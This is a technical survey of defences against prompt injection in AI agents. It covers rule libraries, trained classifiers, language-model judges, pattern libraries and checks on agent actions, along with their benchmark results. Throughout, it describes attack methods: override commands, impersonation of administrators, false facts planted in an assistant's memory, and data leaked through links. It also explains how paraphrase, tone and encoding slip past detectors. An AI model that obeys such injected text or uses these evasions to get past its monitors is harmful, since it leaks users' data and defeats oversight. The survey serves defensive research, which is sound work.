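| JailbreakBench (100) | Harmful requests | 5.0% | 6.0% |

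The project advertises a detection rate of about 97%, measured with garak, NVIDIA's tool for testing language models. That rate covers only jailbreaks typed by users. Across all of garak's attacks, ATR catches fewer than 40%.

AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench test whether a model refuses openly harmful requests, which is a job for safety training or a content filter, so the low scores on them don't show a failure to detect injection. PromptBench is also a poor test of injection, since Ahmed and colleagues describe its injection section as mainly measuring whether a model gets worse at its task. The zero on PromptInject is more serious because its texts are prompt injections that try to replace an application's goal or extract its instructions. ATR attributes the result to paraphrasing, which its patterns cannot match.

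Agent Threat Rules' *Data, benchmarks, and honest limitations* gives "PINT" results of 61.2% recall and 99.6% precision, and version 2.2 had a recall of 62.7%. By June, the project had relabelled the set "PINT-format" and named its sources as public data from deepset and from Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera. The figures therefore should not be compared with other detectors' scores on Lakera's own PINT benchmark.

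ATR also reports 100% precision on most of these sets, including those where it caught nothing or almost nothing. When a test set contains only attacks, no alert can be false, so the figure carries no information. Two other tests are more useful:

- On 65,000 harmless texts, the default setting, which runs every rule that has not been retired, flagged about 9%. A stricter setting flagged about 0.24%. It uses only stable rules and confirms each match with a check of meaning, but it also catches fewer attacks.
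- In a scan of 96,096 published agent skills, an earlier version flagged 1,302, and the project confirmed 751 of them as malware. At least 57.7% of the alerts were therefore correct. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the scan missed.

The default setting flagged 0.25% of harmless texts in the PINT-format set, compared with 9% on other harmless texts, so the false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless texts the testers choose.

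### Why rules that pass their own tests miss other attacks

Lin, speaking for *Agent Threat Rules*, told Help Net Security that every rule in these evaluations had passed its own tests. A rule can do this and still miss most attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to phrase a demand and a rule's pattern matches 20 of them. If the rule's author picks five test attacks from those 20, the rule passes every test but misses 98% of the phrasings.

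A whole library can have the same problem. ATR's version 2.2 added 193 rules to cover garak's attacks, so the 97% partly measures how well the rules fit texts the rule writers had studied. Retiring a single rule for one variant of a well-known jailbreak lowered the figure from 98.0% to 97.2%.

Adding rules may not help much. Between the May and June measurements, ATR grew from about 450 rules to 652, but recall on HackAPrompt rose by only 3.6 points and no other result in the table rose by more than one point. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the new rules covered stolen data and malicious tools, which these sets hardly test.

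*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a later paper on the action-checking engine, tests the limits of adding rules more directly. The study covers commands that agents issue, but the argument also applies to incoming text. Yang distinguishes lexical threats, where a fixed piece of text reveals the danger, from semantic threats, where a harmful action looks the same as a harmless one. For example, an engineer and a thief can use the same command to read a stored password.

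Yang wrote extra rules for cloud systems and tested them on actions he had not used in writing them. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56% but did not change in three categories that depended on intent. Another set of rules, tuned as closely as possible to the development data, reached only 47.6%. His ordinary rules were right on 95.4% of 630 more familiar actions.

Yang concludes that rules cannot separate semantic threats "by construction". This holds for rules that check only the command or the text. A rule that also checks who is asking or where a file is going, such as the list of approved recipients in the email example, can separate some cases that otherwise look identical.

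Rules that see only the text can still catch some paraphrased attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), an engine that relied on regular expressions and a table of word substitutions caught 22 of 30 reworded injections in business documents, but it also flagged 10% of the harmless documents.

### NOVA and PromptIntel

NOVA, an open-source tool with a syntax inspired by YARA, tries to get beyond exact wording by combining three kinds of test in one rule. A NOVA rule for the stranger's email might contain:

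- a keyword or regular expression, such as "meeting notes";
- a reference sentence about sending internal documents to outsiders, with a minimum similarity of, say, 0.6 (a small model converts both texts to lists of numbers and measures how close they are);
- a question for a language model, such as whether the text asks for confidential information, with its own threshold.

The last line of the rule combines the test results. NOVA's template joins them with "or", so any one test can trigger the rule. This can catch a request that avoids the keyword, but each test adds its own false alarms. Joining them with "and" reduces false alarms but misses every attack that avoids the keyword.

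With the third kind of test, rule writers spend less time anticipating how attackers will phrase things and more time anticipating false alarms. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a code-auditing system whose rules consist entirely of instructions to a language model. Much of each rule lists things the model should not report, because the model's main fault is reporting too much.

NOVA is still in beta, and its documentation on the Python package site gives no detection rates. Even a well-written rule checks only the text, so the rule above would flag a partner entitled to the notes as readily as a stranger who is not.

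Nova Hunting, the project behind NOVA, shares rules in a public repository and links them to PromptIntel, a catalogue of adversarial prompts sorted by type. Someone still has to write the rules that detect the catalogued attacks. ATR has a similar catalogue of 80 attack techniques, some of which have no rule yet. Listing those techniques shows users the gaps, when they might otherwise assume that a large library covers everything.

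### Rule layers inside larger defences

Two 2026 studies placed pattern matching in front of other defences. Both combined systems worked well, but neither study reports how much the patterns contributed on their own.

Zhao and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. Across five models, between 10.7% and 29.6% of 169 attacks succeeded. The researchers then added two layers of rules to the agent running GPT-5.3-Codex. The first layer searches incoming text for six families of pattern:

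- commands to override earlier instructions;
- requests to reveal secrets or switch off safety rules;
- claims to be the system, an administrator or a security team;
- attempts to send secrets elsewhere;
- instructions hidden in a page's code;
- suspicious names in structured data.

The second layer checks each tool call before it runs, and a match in the first layer can make this check stricter. With both layers in place, attack success fell from 27.2% to 0%. In a separate test of ordinary work, the defence interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls.

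The second layer included seven rules written specifically for this setting, covering areas such as wallets, firewalls and email, so Zhao and colleagues warn against reading the 0% as general protection. The second layer was probably responsible for much of that result. Attacks through group chat, for example, succeeded every time on all five models and were direct requests with little or no disguise. A plain request to transfer money fits none of the six families, but a check on the transfer itself can still stop it.

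Ahmed and colleagues tested a three-layer defense on a customer-support chatbot that looks up documents before answering. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and two small open models. The first layer combines the rule engine described earlier with a trained classifier. The second labels each text by its source and scans retrieved documents with a shorter list of patterns, and the third checks the chatbot's answer.

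| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless queries blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| First layer only | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Second layer only | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Third layer only | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. The study counts a false positive whenever any layer blocks or alters a harmless query, so adding layers should never lower the rate, but it falls from 5.1% with the first layer to 4.8% with all three. Ahmed and colleagues say the second layer leaves fewer injections for the third to examine, but a harmless query blocked by the first layer would still count as a false positive. They also paraphrased each attack before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the classifier may have trained on paraphrases of the test attacks.

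Of the 32 attacks that got past all three layers, 12 used new phrasing, eight relied on implied instructions in retrieved documents, seven changed the chatbot's behaviour too slightly to raise an alarm, and five built up over several turns.

### How well rules cover the four manipulations

Rules work best against attacks that have a fixed form, such as counterfeit system labels, text hidden in a page's code and known malicious commands in a skill. They are much less reliable when the attack is written as a plausible memo. ATR's version 2.2 lists EchoLeak among the vulnerabilities related to its injection rules, and it has rules for links that carry data out. Such a rule might recognise the suspicious link in the EchoLeak email, but the rest of the email read like ordinary guidance for staff. A false refund policy contains even less that a rule could match.

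Stock claims of authority are also easy to match, and both LivePI and ATR have patterns for messages that impersonate systems or administrators. A rule cannot flag every message from someone who claims to be a colleague or a bank, because most such messages are genuine. These rules may also add little protection for the better models, which already tend to catch open claims of authority.

Rule libraries are weakest against attacks that escalate over several messages. ATR judges each event separately, and Agent Threat Rules' *pyATR*, the documentation for its Python engine, rules out multi-turn analysis. Adding up matches over a session does not help against Crescendo-style attacks, whose messages match no rules. Zhao and colleagues' second layer carries some information forward. Once an agent has opened something sensitive, later actions that could send data out need approval. This rule depends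 on what the agent has done, so it works even if every message seemed innocent.

Detection of combined attacks depends largely on whether normalising the text exposes the words that the rules match. According to ATR, its injection rules catch several encodings, but its guide also names encoding as one of the garak families that its patterns deliberately leave out. Users who expect encoded attacks should therefore test their own engine before relying on it.

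### The case for rules

Rules are fast enough to run on everything an agent reads. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, pattern matching took a median of 2.1 milliseconds, compared with 18.4 for the classifier. ATR's estimates are under 5 milliseconds for its patterns and about 500 for a language model acting as judge. Rules also run locally with no fee per message, so a company can use them to handle familiar attacks and save slower checks for the rest.

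Corll (2026) argues in *The Mirror Design Pattern* that the first detector should not follow instructions, because the text it examines may contain instructions aimed at it. A rule engine doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't use them to change its result. It also gives the same result for the same text every time. But if its rules are public, an attacker can test a message against them before sending it.

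Alerts from a rule library are easy to explain because an engineer can see which rule matched and on which words. She can then decide whether the alert was justified and correct the pattern if it was not. This is much harder with a classifier that returns only a score, such as 0.83.

Written rules also let one company describe an attack it has suffered so that others can search for it. ATR's rules can be converted into searches for Splunk and Elastic, two widely used systems for monitoring logs. *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)*, a reference page in the AI governance framework of FINOS, an open-source finance foundation, lists three of the rules by number. One covers attackers who send a person so many approval requests that she stops reading them. A bank can look up that rule by its number to find out what it detects, whichever security product the bank uses.

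## Detectors that judge meaning rather than wording

Rules work well on attacks that use familiar words and poorly on the rest. *Beyond Pattern Matching* ran a set of regular expressions on 8,276 attacks from three academic benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions, but only about 37% of those that looked like an ordinary task. Developers have tried to close this gap with detectors that respond to what a text means. There are three main designs:

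| Design | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (Llama Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard) | One piece of text, such as an email | A small network, trained on labelled examples, scores the text | A label: injection or harmless |
| Prompted language model (PromptArmor) | A tool result | A general-purpose model looks for an injection and quotes any it finds | The tool result with the injection cut out |
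| Library of risk patterns (ALRPHFS) | A user's request or an agent's next action | The system summarises it, compares it with stored patterns and reasons about unclear cases | Allow, block or verify first |

### Trained classifiers

Meta released Llama Prompt Guard 2 in 2025 in two sizes, with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both are tiny compared with the models that run agents. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes a similar classifier, since renamed PIGuard. Li and Liu trained DeBERTa, an existing language model, on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. The resulting classifier reads up to 512 tokens and labels them as an injection or as harmless. In their tests, this took about 15 milliseconds, compared with almost eight seconds for GPT-4o.

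A classifier learns whatever separates attacks from harmless text in its training data, which may be wording rather than meaning. If many of the attacks contain the word "ignore", it can learn to treat that word as a sign of attack. It may then flag a programmer who asks whether she can ignore a warning in her code. Li and Liu call this over-defence.

The NotInject test set measures whether detectors mistake harmless text for an attack because of the words it contains. To build it, researchers looked for words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, and a language model and three people with security expertise narrowed down the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the words, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand.

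| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI's classifier, version 2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The first Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack but flagged most of the harmless texts. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, flagged only one NotInject sentence but missed most attacks. NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. A NotInject result therefore means little without the detector's recall. The table dates from 2024 and doesn't cover Prompt Guard 2.

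Some newer models still react to vocabulary. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for three general safety models, none of them injection detectors. Granite flagged 1.8% of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, and LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the sentences.

Adding attacks to the training data can make over-defence worse. Li and Liu noticed that their data had few injections in formats such as spreadsheets and log files, so they added 435 examples. Recall rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the share of NotInject sentences wrongly flagged rose from 24.8% to 35.7%.

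To reduce false alarms, Li and Liu fed the trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged pointed to a shortcut it had learned. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch. The false alarm rate on NotInject fell to 12.7%, and recall rose slightly to 77.4%. However, GPT-4o-mini also wrote NotInject, in much the same way, so the improvement might be smaller on sentences that people write.

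### Techniques borrowed from other fields

*Beyond Pattern Matching*, published in April 2026 and revised in July, proposes seven detection techniques, each borrowed from a field outside AI security. By July its author had built four and measured three.

The most useful of the three comes from biology, where researchers align two DNA or protein sequences to find stretches that are similar despite mutations. The detector aligns incoming text with 187 known attack phrases. It adds 3 points for each matching word and 2 for a listed synonym, and subtracts 1 for a mismatch or an extra word. If "cancel my last order" were a known phrase and "void" a listed synonym of "cancel", then "void my last order" would score 11 points, compared with 12 for an exact match. A regular expression written for the original phrase would miss it.

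| Test set | Attacks caught by rules alone | With alignment | Harmless texts flagged by rules alone | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (60 attacks, 56 harmless) | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDojo (35 attacks, 97 harmless) | 17 | 18 | 11 | 14 |
| LLMail-Inject (1,000 attacks) | 978 | 980 | – | – |
| NotInject (339 harmless) | – | – | 3 | 13 |

Alignment helped a lot on deepset, where many attacks are paraphrases, but hardly at all elsewhere. The extra false alarms on NotInject are another case of over-defence. For example, a request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration resembles an attempt to extract a system prompt. The synonym list is public, so an attacker can choose words that are not on it.

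The second technique comes from forensic linguistics. An injected passage usually has a different author from the text around it, so the detector looks for sudden changes in features such as sentence length and capitalisation. The technique made no difference on the five public test sets, partly because it ignores texts shorter than 100 tokens. On a set of 30 attacks that the paper's author wrote knowing what the detector measures, it raised the number caught from 24 to 30. But it caught none of 30 reworded attacks in business documents, because their tone matched the surrounding text.

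The third technique tracks sources that keep sending texts just below the alarm threshold, and lowers the threshold for those sources. In its one test, the detector blocked an eleventh text from a source after ten near misses, but allowed a text with the same score from another source. The test shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would catch a real attacker.

The fourth technique gives the agent fake tools that have no legitimate use, so any attempt to call one is a warning sign. It has passed software tests, but the author has not measured it on a benchmark. The other three exist only as designs.

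### Asking a language model to look

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) directly uses a large language model, which can understand a text in a way those techniques cannot. Before the agent reads a tool result, a program sends it to a second model and asks whether it contains an injection. If the model finds one, it quotes the passage. The program then finds the quoted words in the tool result and deletes them, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation because models do not always copy exactly. The agent reads what remains, so if one email in an inbox contains an injection, an assistant could still summarise the others.

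Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with an agent running GPT-4.1. At least one of four stock attacks succeeded in 54.5% of cases without a defence, and none succeeded when GPT-4.1 also acted as the judge. The judge missed 0.13% of the contaminated tool results and flagged 0.56% of the clean ones, while ProtectAI's classifier missed 22% and flagged 28%. GPT-4.1 could therefore recognise injections when asked to look for them, although it often obeyed them when working on a task.

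The judge has to be a capable model. GPT-3.5 had not learned the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of the attacks. Adding a definition to its prompt cut that to 16% but raised false alarms from almost none to 11%. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean results. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it missed 76% of the attacks instead. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors either way.

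All four attacks in this test used well-known templates, such as a command to ignore previous instructions or a notice marked as important. A judge can spot these without checking whether anything in the message is false.

### Orders and false statements

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (*When Agents Remember Too Much*, July 2026) tested detectors on less obvious attacks against assistants with long-term memory. In one example, an email gives a false new address for a colleague. The assistant saves it and later sends the user's message for that colleague to the attacker.

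The researchers wrote 16 scenarios using emails and calendar invitations, each in two versions. The directive version gives orders, while the descriptive version states false facts or makes polite requests. Across five memory systems and four models, the assistants saved the planted text about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. These averages come mainly from the descriptive version.

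| Detector | Directive version caught | Descriptive version caught |
|---|---|---|
| DataFilter, a Llama model trained to detect injections | 0% | 0% |
| PromptArmor, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge | 85% | 6% |

Torres and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.4-mini tended to flag authoritative-sounding text as an injection. The judge was supposed to assess meaning but relied heavily on tone, much as the over-defensive classifiers relied on vocabulary. The test used attacks that the researchers wrote themselves and only one small judge, so a stronger model might catch more than 6%. The researchers also don't report how often either detector flagged harmless messages.

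### Detecting a lie without the facts

OpenAI argues that this kind of failure is to be expected, because detecting a well-developed attack in incoming text is the same problem as detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context. OpenAI supports this argument with reasoning but gives no detection rates.

That reasoning seems sound for the change of address. A genuine notice and a fake one can be identical except for the address, and nothing in the text shows which address belongs to the colleague, so a better understanding of language would not help a detector tell them apart.

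The test results mostly fit OpenAI's argument. PromptArmor's near-perfect score on AgentDojo is consistent with it, since those attacks were easy to recognize as attacks. The fall from 85% to 6% is roughly what we would expect if the argument were right. EchoLeak, the email that passed Microsoft's classifier by posing as guidance for staff, also fits.

But a detector can be given more context. Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry that checks each item before the assistant saves it. In the strictest version, a language model scores the item on seven points, including who sent it, whether it contradicts information the assistant already has, whether anyone could verify it, and whether it could change the assistant's behaviour. Ordinary code combines the scores, and a second model checks for signs that the item manipulated the first.

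On average, only 15% of the descriptive attacks got past this check with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash, compared with 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A simpler version, which only tested whether the information might be useful later, let about 97% through with GPT-5.4-mini. Some lies are evidently much easier to catch when the detector has information about who is speaking and what else is on record.

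It is unclear how much of the improvement came from context, because the checklist's questions are also more pointed than PromptArmor's. The same people wrote the attacks and the checklist, and they did not design the attacks to get around it. The check had little effect on the assistants' ordinary work in a simulated week of office tasks. Still, a client who really has changed her address starts with a low trust score because she is outside the company.

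OpenAI concludes that developers should limit the damage a successful lie can do. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker whose company caps the refunds he can give because some customers will deceive him.

### ALRPHFS, a library of abstract patterns

A detector can also gain context by looking at what the agent is about to do. *ALRPHFS* (Xiang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) combines this with a pattern library. Each entry describes a harmful request or action in general terms, whereas ATR and NOVA rules examine a text.

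The library starts from R-Judge, a collection of 569 recorded agent sessions labelled safe or unsafe. The system reduces each unsafe session to a short pattern. In one session, an agent received an email requesting permanent access to a smart lock for a stranger, and granted it. The pattern records only that an agent followed a third party's instructions and gave unauthorised access. Because it leaves out the lock and the wording of the email, it could also match an agent that opens a private folder to an outsider.

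Many sessions produce nearly the same pattern, so the system removes duplicates. Like NOVA, it compares meanings by converting text to lists of numbers, and it groups patterns whose numbers are close. From each group it keeps the most central pattern, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from those it has kept:

next = argmax_i min_{m ∈ M} ‖e_i − e_m‖

Here e_i is the list of numbers for pattern i, and M is the set of patterns kept so far. The formula picks the pattern whose nearest kept neighbour is farthest away, so each addition covers something the others do not.

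An adversarial loop then runs offline, before anyone uses the detector. GPT-4o rewrites harmful sessions while preserving their purpose, and the detector checks the new versions. When it misses one, the system identifies the cause, then edits a pattern or adds one. It tests the changed library on old and new attacks and undoes the change if detection gets worse. Attacks that got through become starting points for the next round.

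The loop also includes harmless sessions that look like attacks. In one, an agent received an email asking for stored passwords and warned its user. The detector flagged the agent because the pattern covered any handling of such requests. The revised pattern covers only complying with them.

In use, the system summarises each request from the user, and each action the agent is about to take, in the same general terms. It then scores the summary against every pattern:

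s = αb + (1 − α)d

In this formula, b measures shared keywords, d measures similarity of meaning, and α sets their relative weight. If the best score passes a threshold, the system blocks the action immediately. Xiang and colleagues call this fast thinking.

A lower score leads to slow thinking, in which a language model evaluates the action together with the closest patterns and the session history. The model blocks clearly harmful actions and allows clearly safe ones. In unclear cases, it allows reversible actions and monitors the results, but it must gather evidence before allowing irreversible ones, such as sending the meeting notes to an outside address.

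Xiang and colleagues compared ALRPHFS with a baseline in which the same models saw one worked example and then judged requests and actions without a library. The table shows accuracy on attacks from Agent Security Bench.

| Type of attack | GPT-4o-mini alone | With ALRPHFS | Claude 3.5 Haiku alone | With ALRPHFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 57.5% | 80.0% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Injection in tool results | 72.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
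| Poisoned memory | 92.5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Mixed | 65.0% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 67.5% |

The percentages look like multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases of each type. GPT-4o-mini's gain on injections in tool results would then be only two cases, though Claude's would be eight. Neither model improved on poisoned memory.

In a second test, on risky behaviour with no attacker involved, ALRPHFS with GPT-4o-mini missed 28.6% of harmful sessions and flagged 19.2% of harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini alone missed 50.0% and flagged 26.1%. Even at the lower rate, the detector would interrupt almost one harmless session in five, which users would find hard to tolerate.

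The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy on attacks | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.4% | 21.8% | 21.7% |
| Without slow thinking | 39.4% | 52.1% | 11.3% |
| Without removing duplicates | 63.8% | 30.8% | 26.1% |
| Without the adversarial loop | 63.8% | 34.6% | 34.8% |

Matching against the library was a poor detector by itself. The patterns seem to be most useful as reference cases for the model that does the reasoning, though that model also makes the system slower and more expensive than a rule engine. Leaving duplicates in the library reduced accuracy on attacks as much as skipping the adversarial loop.

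### When more attacks add little

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., November 2026), a study of training data, found a similar problem. Developers often harden an agent by running an automated attack tool against it, collecting the attacks that work, and training the agent to resist them. The study examined whether a tool that finds more attacks produces a safer agent.

The researchers compared RL-Hammer with the tool introduced in *PISmith* (2026). Both are language models that learn by trial and error to write injections. Each attacked two small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.8% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.4% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained copies of each model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of correct behaviour. They then tested the copies against three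 new attack methods on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. The table gives the success rate of whichever method worked best.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |

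In three of the four comparisons, the larger collection produced the agent that was easier to hijack. But only the first gap is large, at 19 tasks against 11, while the others are one or two tasks each. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. The results are good evidence that a larger collection does not guarantee a safer agent, but much weaker evidence that it generally makes an agent less safe.

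This is probably because the attacks used nearly the same method. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by reusing the trick than by looking for another. Both tools have safeguards against repetition, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy its safeguard by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

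To check this explanation, He, Wang and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic strategies and scored, from 0 to 1, how well these strategies explained attacks from a separate collection. The score should have kept rising if the tools had kept finding new strategies. For RL-Hammer it levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and for PISmith it stalled or fell after the early rounds.

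PIPETTE gives a successful attack an extra reward of 1 minus its similarity score against the strategies already found, so repeating an old trick gets almost no extra reward. Its collection reached about 0.60 on the same model. OpenAI takes another approach with GPT-Red, which *PISmith* describes as an attacker trained alongside the models it attacks. As those models learn to resist old tricks, the attacker has to find new ones.

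A pattern library is better measured by how many attack methods it covers than by how many entries it has. Deleting exact copies removes only some of the duplication, because two attacks can use the same method with hardly any words in common. Before adding an attack, a maintainer could write down how it misleads the agent and check whether an existing entry already covers that. If one does, the new text is probably more useful as a test case than as a new entry.

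He, Wang and colleagues trained agents rather than testing libraries, so the comparison has limits. A duplicate regular expression wastes a little time but does not stop another rule from matching. Duplicates can do more harm in a library like ALRPHFS, which passes only the closest few patterns to the reasoning model, because several versions of one pattern could crowd out a more relevant one. Xiang and colleagues themselves blame the lost accuracy on ambiguous matches.

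Maintainers also need to collect harmless near misses, as the developers of PIGuard and ALRPHFS did.

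## Checking an agent's actions against its task

A detector that examines an email relies on text the attacker wrote. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) attributes the failure of many defences to this, because an attacker can keep the request and change the features the detector checks. The alternative is to check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task. The attacker did not write the task and, if the harness stores it separately, cannot change it.

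The check has to cover every step. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes task alignment, where the agent's work as a whole serves the user's goal, from action alignment, where each action does. An email assistant could write an accurate summary but also send the meeting notes to a stranger, and someone who reviewed only the summary would miss the leak.

### SUPERVISOR and its two variables

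SUPERVISOR, the defence Wu and colleagues built against their own AgentBait attacks, intercepts each action the agent plans before the browser carries it out. Its design is based on two variables.

Environment consistency, α, compares what a web page claims with what the agent already knows:

- **α = 0** means that they conflict. For example, the agent has the bank's real web address, and the page uses a different one.
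- **α = 1** means that they do not conflict. The page may still be lying in a way the agent cannot check.

Intention consistency, γ, compares the action with the user's goal:

- **γ = −1** means that the action conflicts with the goal, as when the user asked the agent only to read product reviews and it downloads software.
- **γ = 0** means that the action seems to fit but goes too far, as when the agent gives a bank card number to complete a survey.
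- **γ = +1** means that the task requires the action, such as entering a passenger's details to book a flight.

Wu and colleagues consider an agent deceived if it takes the harmful step when α is 0 or γ is 0 or less. Both variables are necessary because an agent can do exactly what the user wanted (γ = +1) on a counterfeit site (α = 0). This combination had the highest attack success rate, 81.0%, and a check on the action alone would have missed these attacks.

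SUPERVISOR uses a language model to estimate these values in four steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the model turns the user's request into a permission list with two limits. One covers actions: browsing only, risky clicks such as downloads, or writing and submitting. The other covers data: generic text, personal information, or sensitive identifiers such as card numbers.
2. When the agent reaches a button or form, the model compares the surrounding text with the background facts in the user's prompt.
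3. The model works out what a click would really do, since many frameworks record downloads and authorisations simply as clicks. It also rates the sensitivity of anything the agent is about to type.
4. SUPERVISOR blocks the action if the page contradicts the background or the action exceeds either limit. It then issues a warning that identifies the problem. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

The limits are a rough substitute for γ. If a survey legitimately needs a phone number, the list has to allow personal information, which also permits a home address the survey does not need.

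### Applying both checks to the email

Suppose the user asks for a summary of her inbox, and the stranger poses as the chief executive in his request for the meeting notes. If the assistant's background information includes the chief executive's real address, the stranger's address won't match it, so α = 0 and SUPERVISOR blocks the reply. If the stranger makes no claim about himself, α = 1, but the second check still catches the reply because a summary requires only reading, and sending a message exceeds the limit on actions.

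Now suppose the user asks the assistant to answer routine requests in her inbox, so the permission list has to allow sending. The stranger writes that he missed last week's meeting and would like the notes, and the background doesn't show who was invited. The correct value of γ is 0, because the user did not mean to send internal notes to outsiders. But SUPERVISOR would probably allow the email, because the notes contain no card number or home address and the model might well rate them as generic text. The model made a similar mistake in the researchers' tests, when it rated an office address as generic.

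Someone would have to record in advance who was invited or where the notes may go, as with a list of approved recipients. The restructuring email sent to ChatGPT exploited a similarly broad request.

### How well SUPERVISOR worked

SUPERVISOR reduced attack success by an average of 78.1% in relative terms, which would take the overall rate from 67.5% to about 15%. The next best defence, AGrail, reduced it by 63.9%. Wu and colleagues also ran 500 harmless web tasks with each defence to measure its effect on ordinary work.

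| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.7% |
| SUPERVISOR | Checks the page and the action | 79.0% |
| Safety-Prompt | Adds safety rules to the agent's planning prompt | 81.4% |
| Task-Specific | Adds a warning to the user's request | 77.6% |
| ATHENA | Judges actions by comparison with safe and unsafe examples | 74.7% |
| AGrail | Writes a safety checklist for the task and checks each action against it | 72.4% |

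Safety-Prompt cost almost nothing but gave the weakest protection. SUPERVISOR added 7.7% to running time, less than AGrail or ATHENA.

The test prompts made checking easier for SUPERVISOR than it would be in practice. In three of the five combinations of α and γ, the prompt contained a fact that contradicted the page's false claim, and some prompts explicitly prohibited the harmful action. Few users would think to say that a job application requires no identity number. The easier prompts may also explain why the choice of model had little effect. On a sample of 100 tasks, 17.2% of attacks succeeded whether SUPERVISOR used GPT-5 or the small Qwen3-8B. Still, the agents had the same facts and often ignored them, so a separate check for contradictions seems to help.

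Wu and colleagues did not test SUPERVISOR against attackers who knew about it. Such an attacker could write text aimed at SUPERVISOR, because its first check reads the page. Google avoids this in Chrome with its User Alignment Critic, a separate model that can veto an agent's actions. SecurityWeek reports that the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a page cannot reach it directly. But a checker that never receives the page cannot detect that the page contradicts a known fact.

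### Sources, sinks and capped refunds

OpenAI uses a method from conventional security called source-sink analysis. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the email example, the source is the stranger's message and the sink is the mail tool. An assistant that reads strangers' mail will always have a source, so the developer has to limit the sink.

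OpenAI applies the same reasoning when it compares an agent to a customer-service worker whose refunds are capped. The worker has rules to follow, but customers may threaten him or falsely claim that a refund never arrived. If the payment system limits each refund to $50, one convincing lie costs the employer at most $50. The employer also needs a limit on total refunds, because a customer could repeat the lie.

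Caps work well for money but less well for secrets, because one message can reveal a whole file. To protect secrets, the developer needs a check before the agent sends anything out. OpenAI says that most attempts to extract information from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. For the rest, OpenAI uses Safe Url, which detects when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and looks for another way to do the task.

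Links need special attention because a web address can carry data. If an attacker gets an agent to load an address containing the user's private details, those details appear in the attacker's server logs. The user may see nothing, because the agent only has to load an image from that address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites does not solve this, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would click through them.

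Safe Url instead checks the exact address against an index of public pages, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets, so the agent can load it automatically. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user has to approve the link after seeing a warning. Harmless links can also trigger the warning. For example, OpenAI asks users to confirm every link to a site that has opted out of the index. The check covers only whether the address leaks the user's data, so a page that passes can still contain lies or injected instructions.

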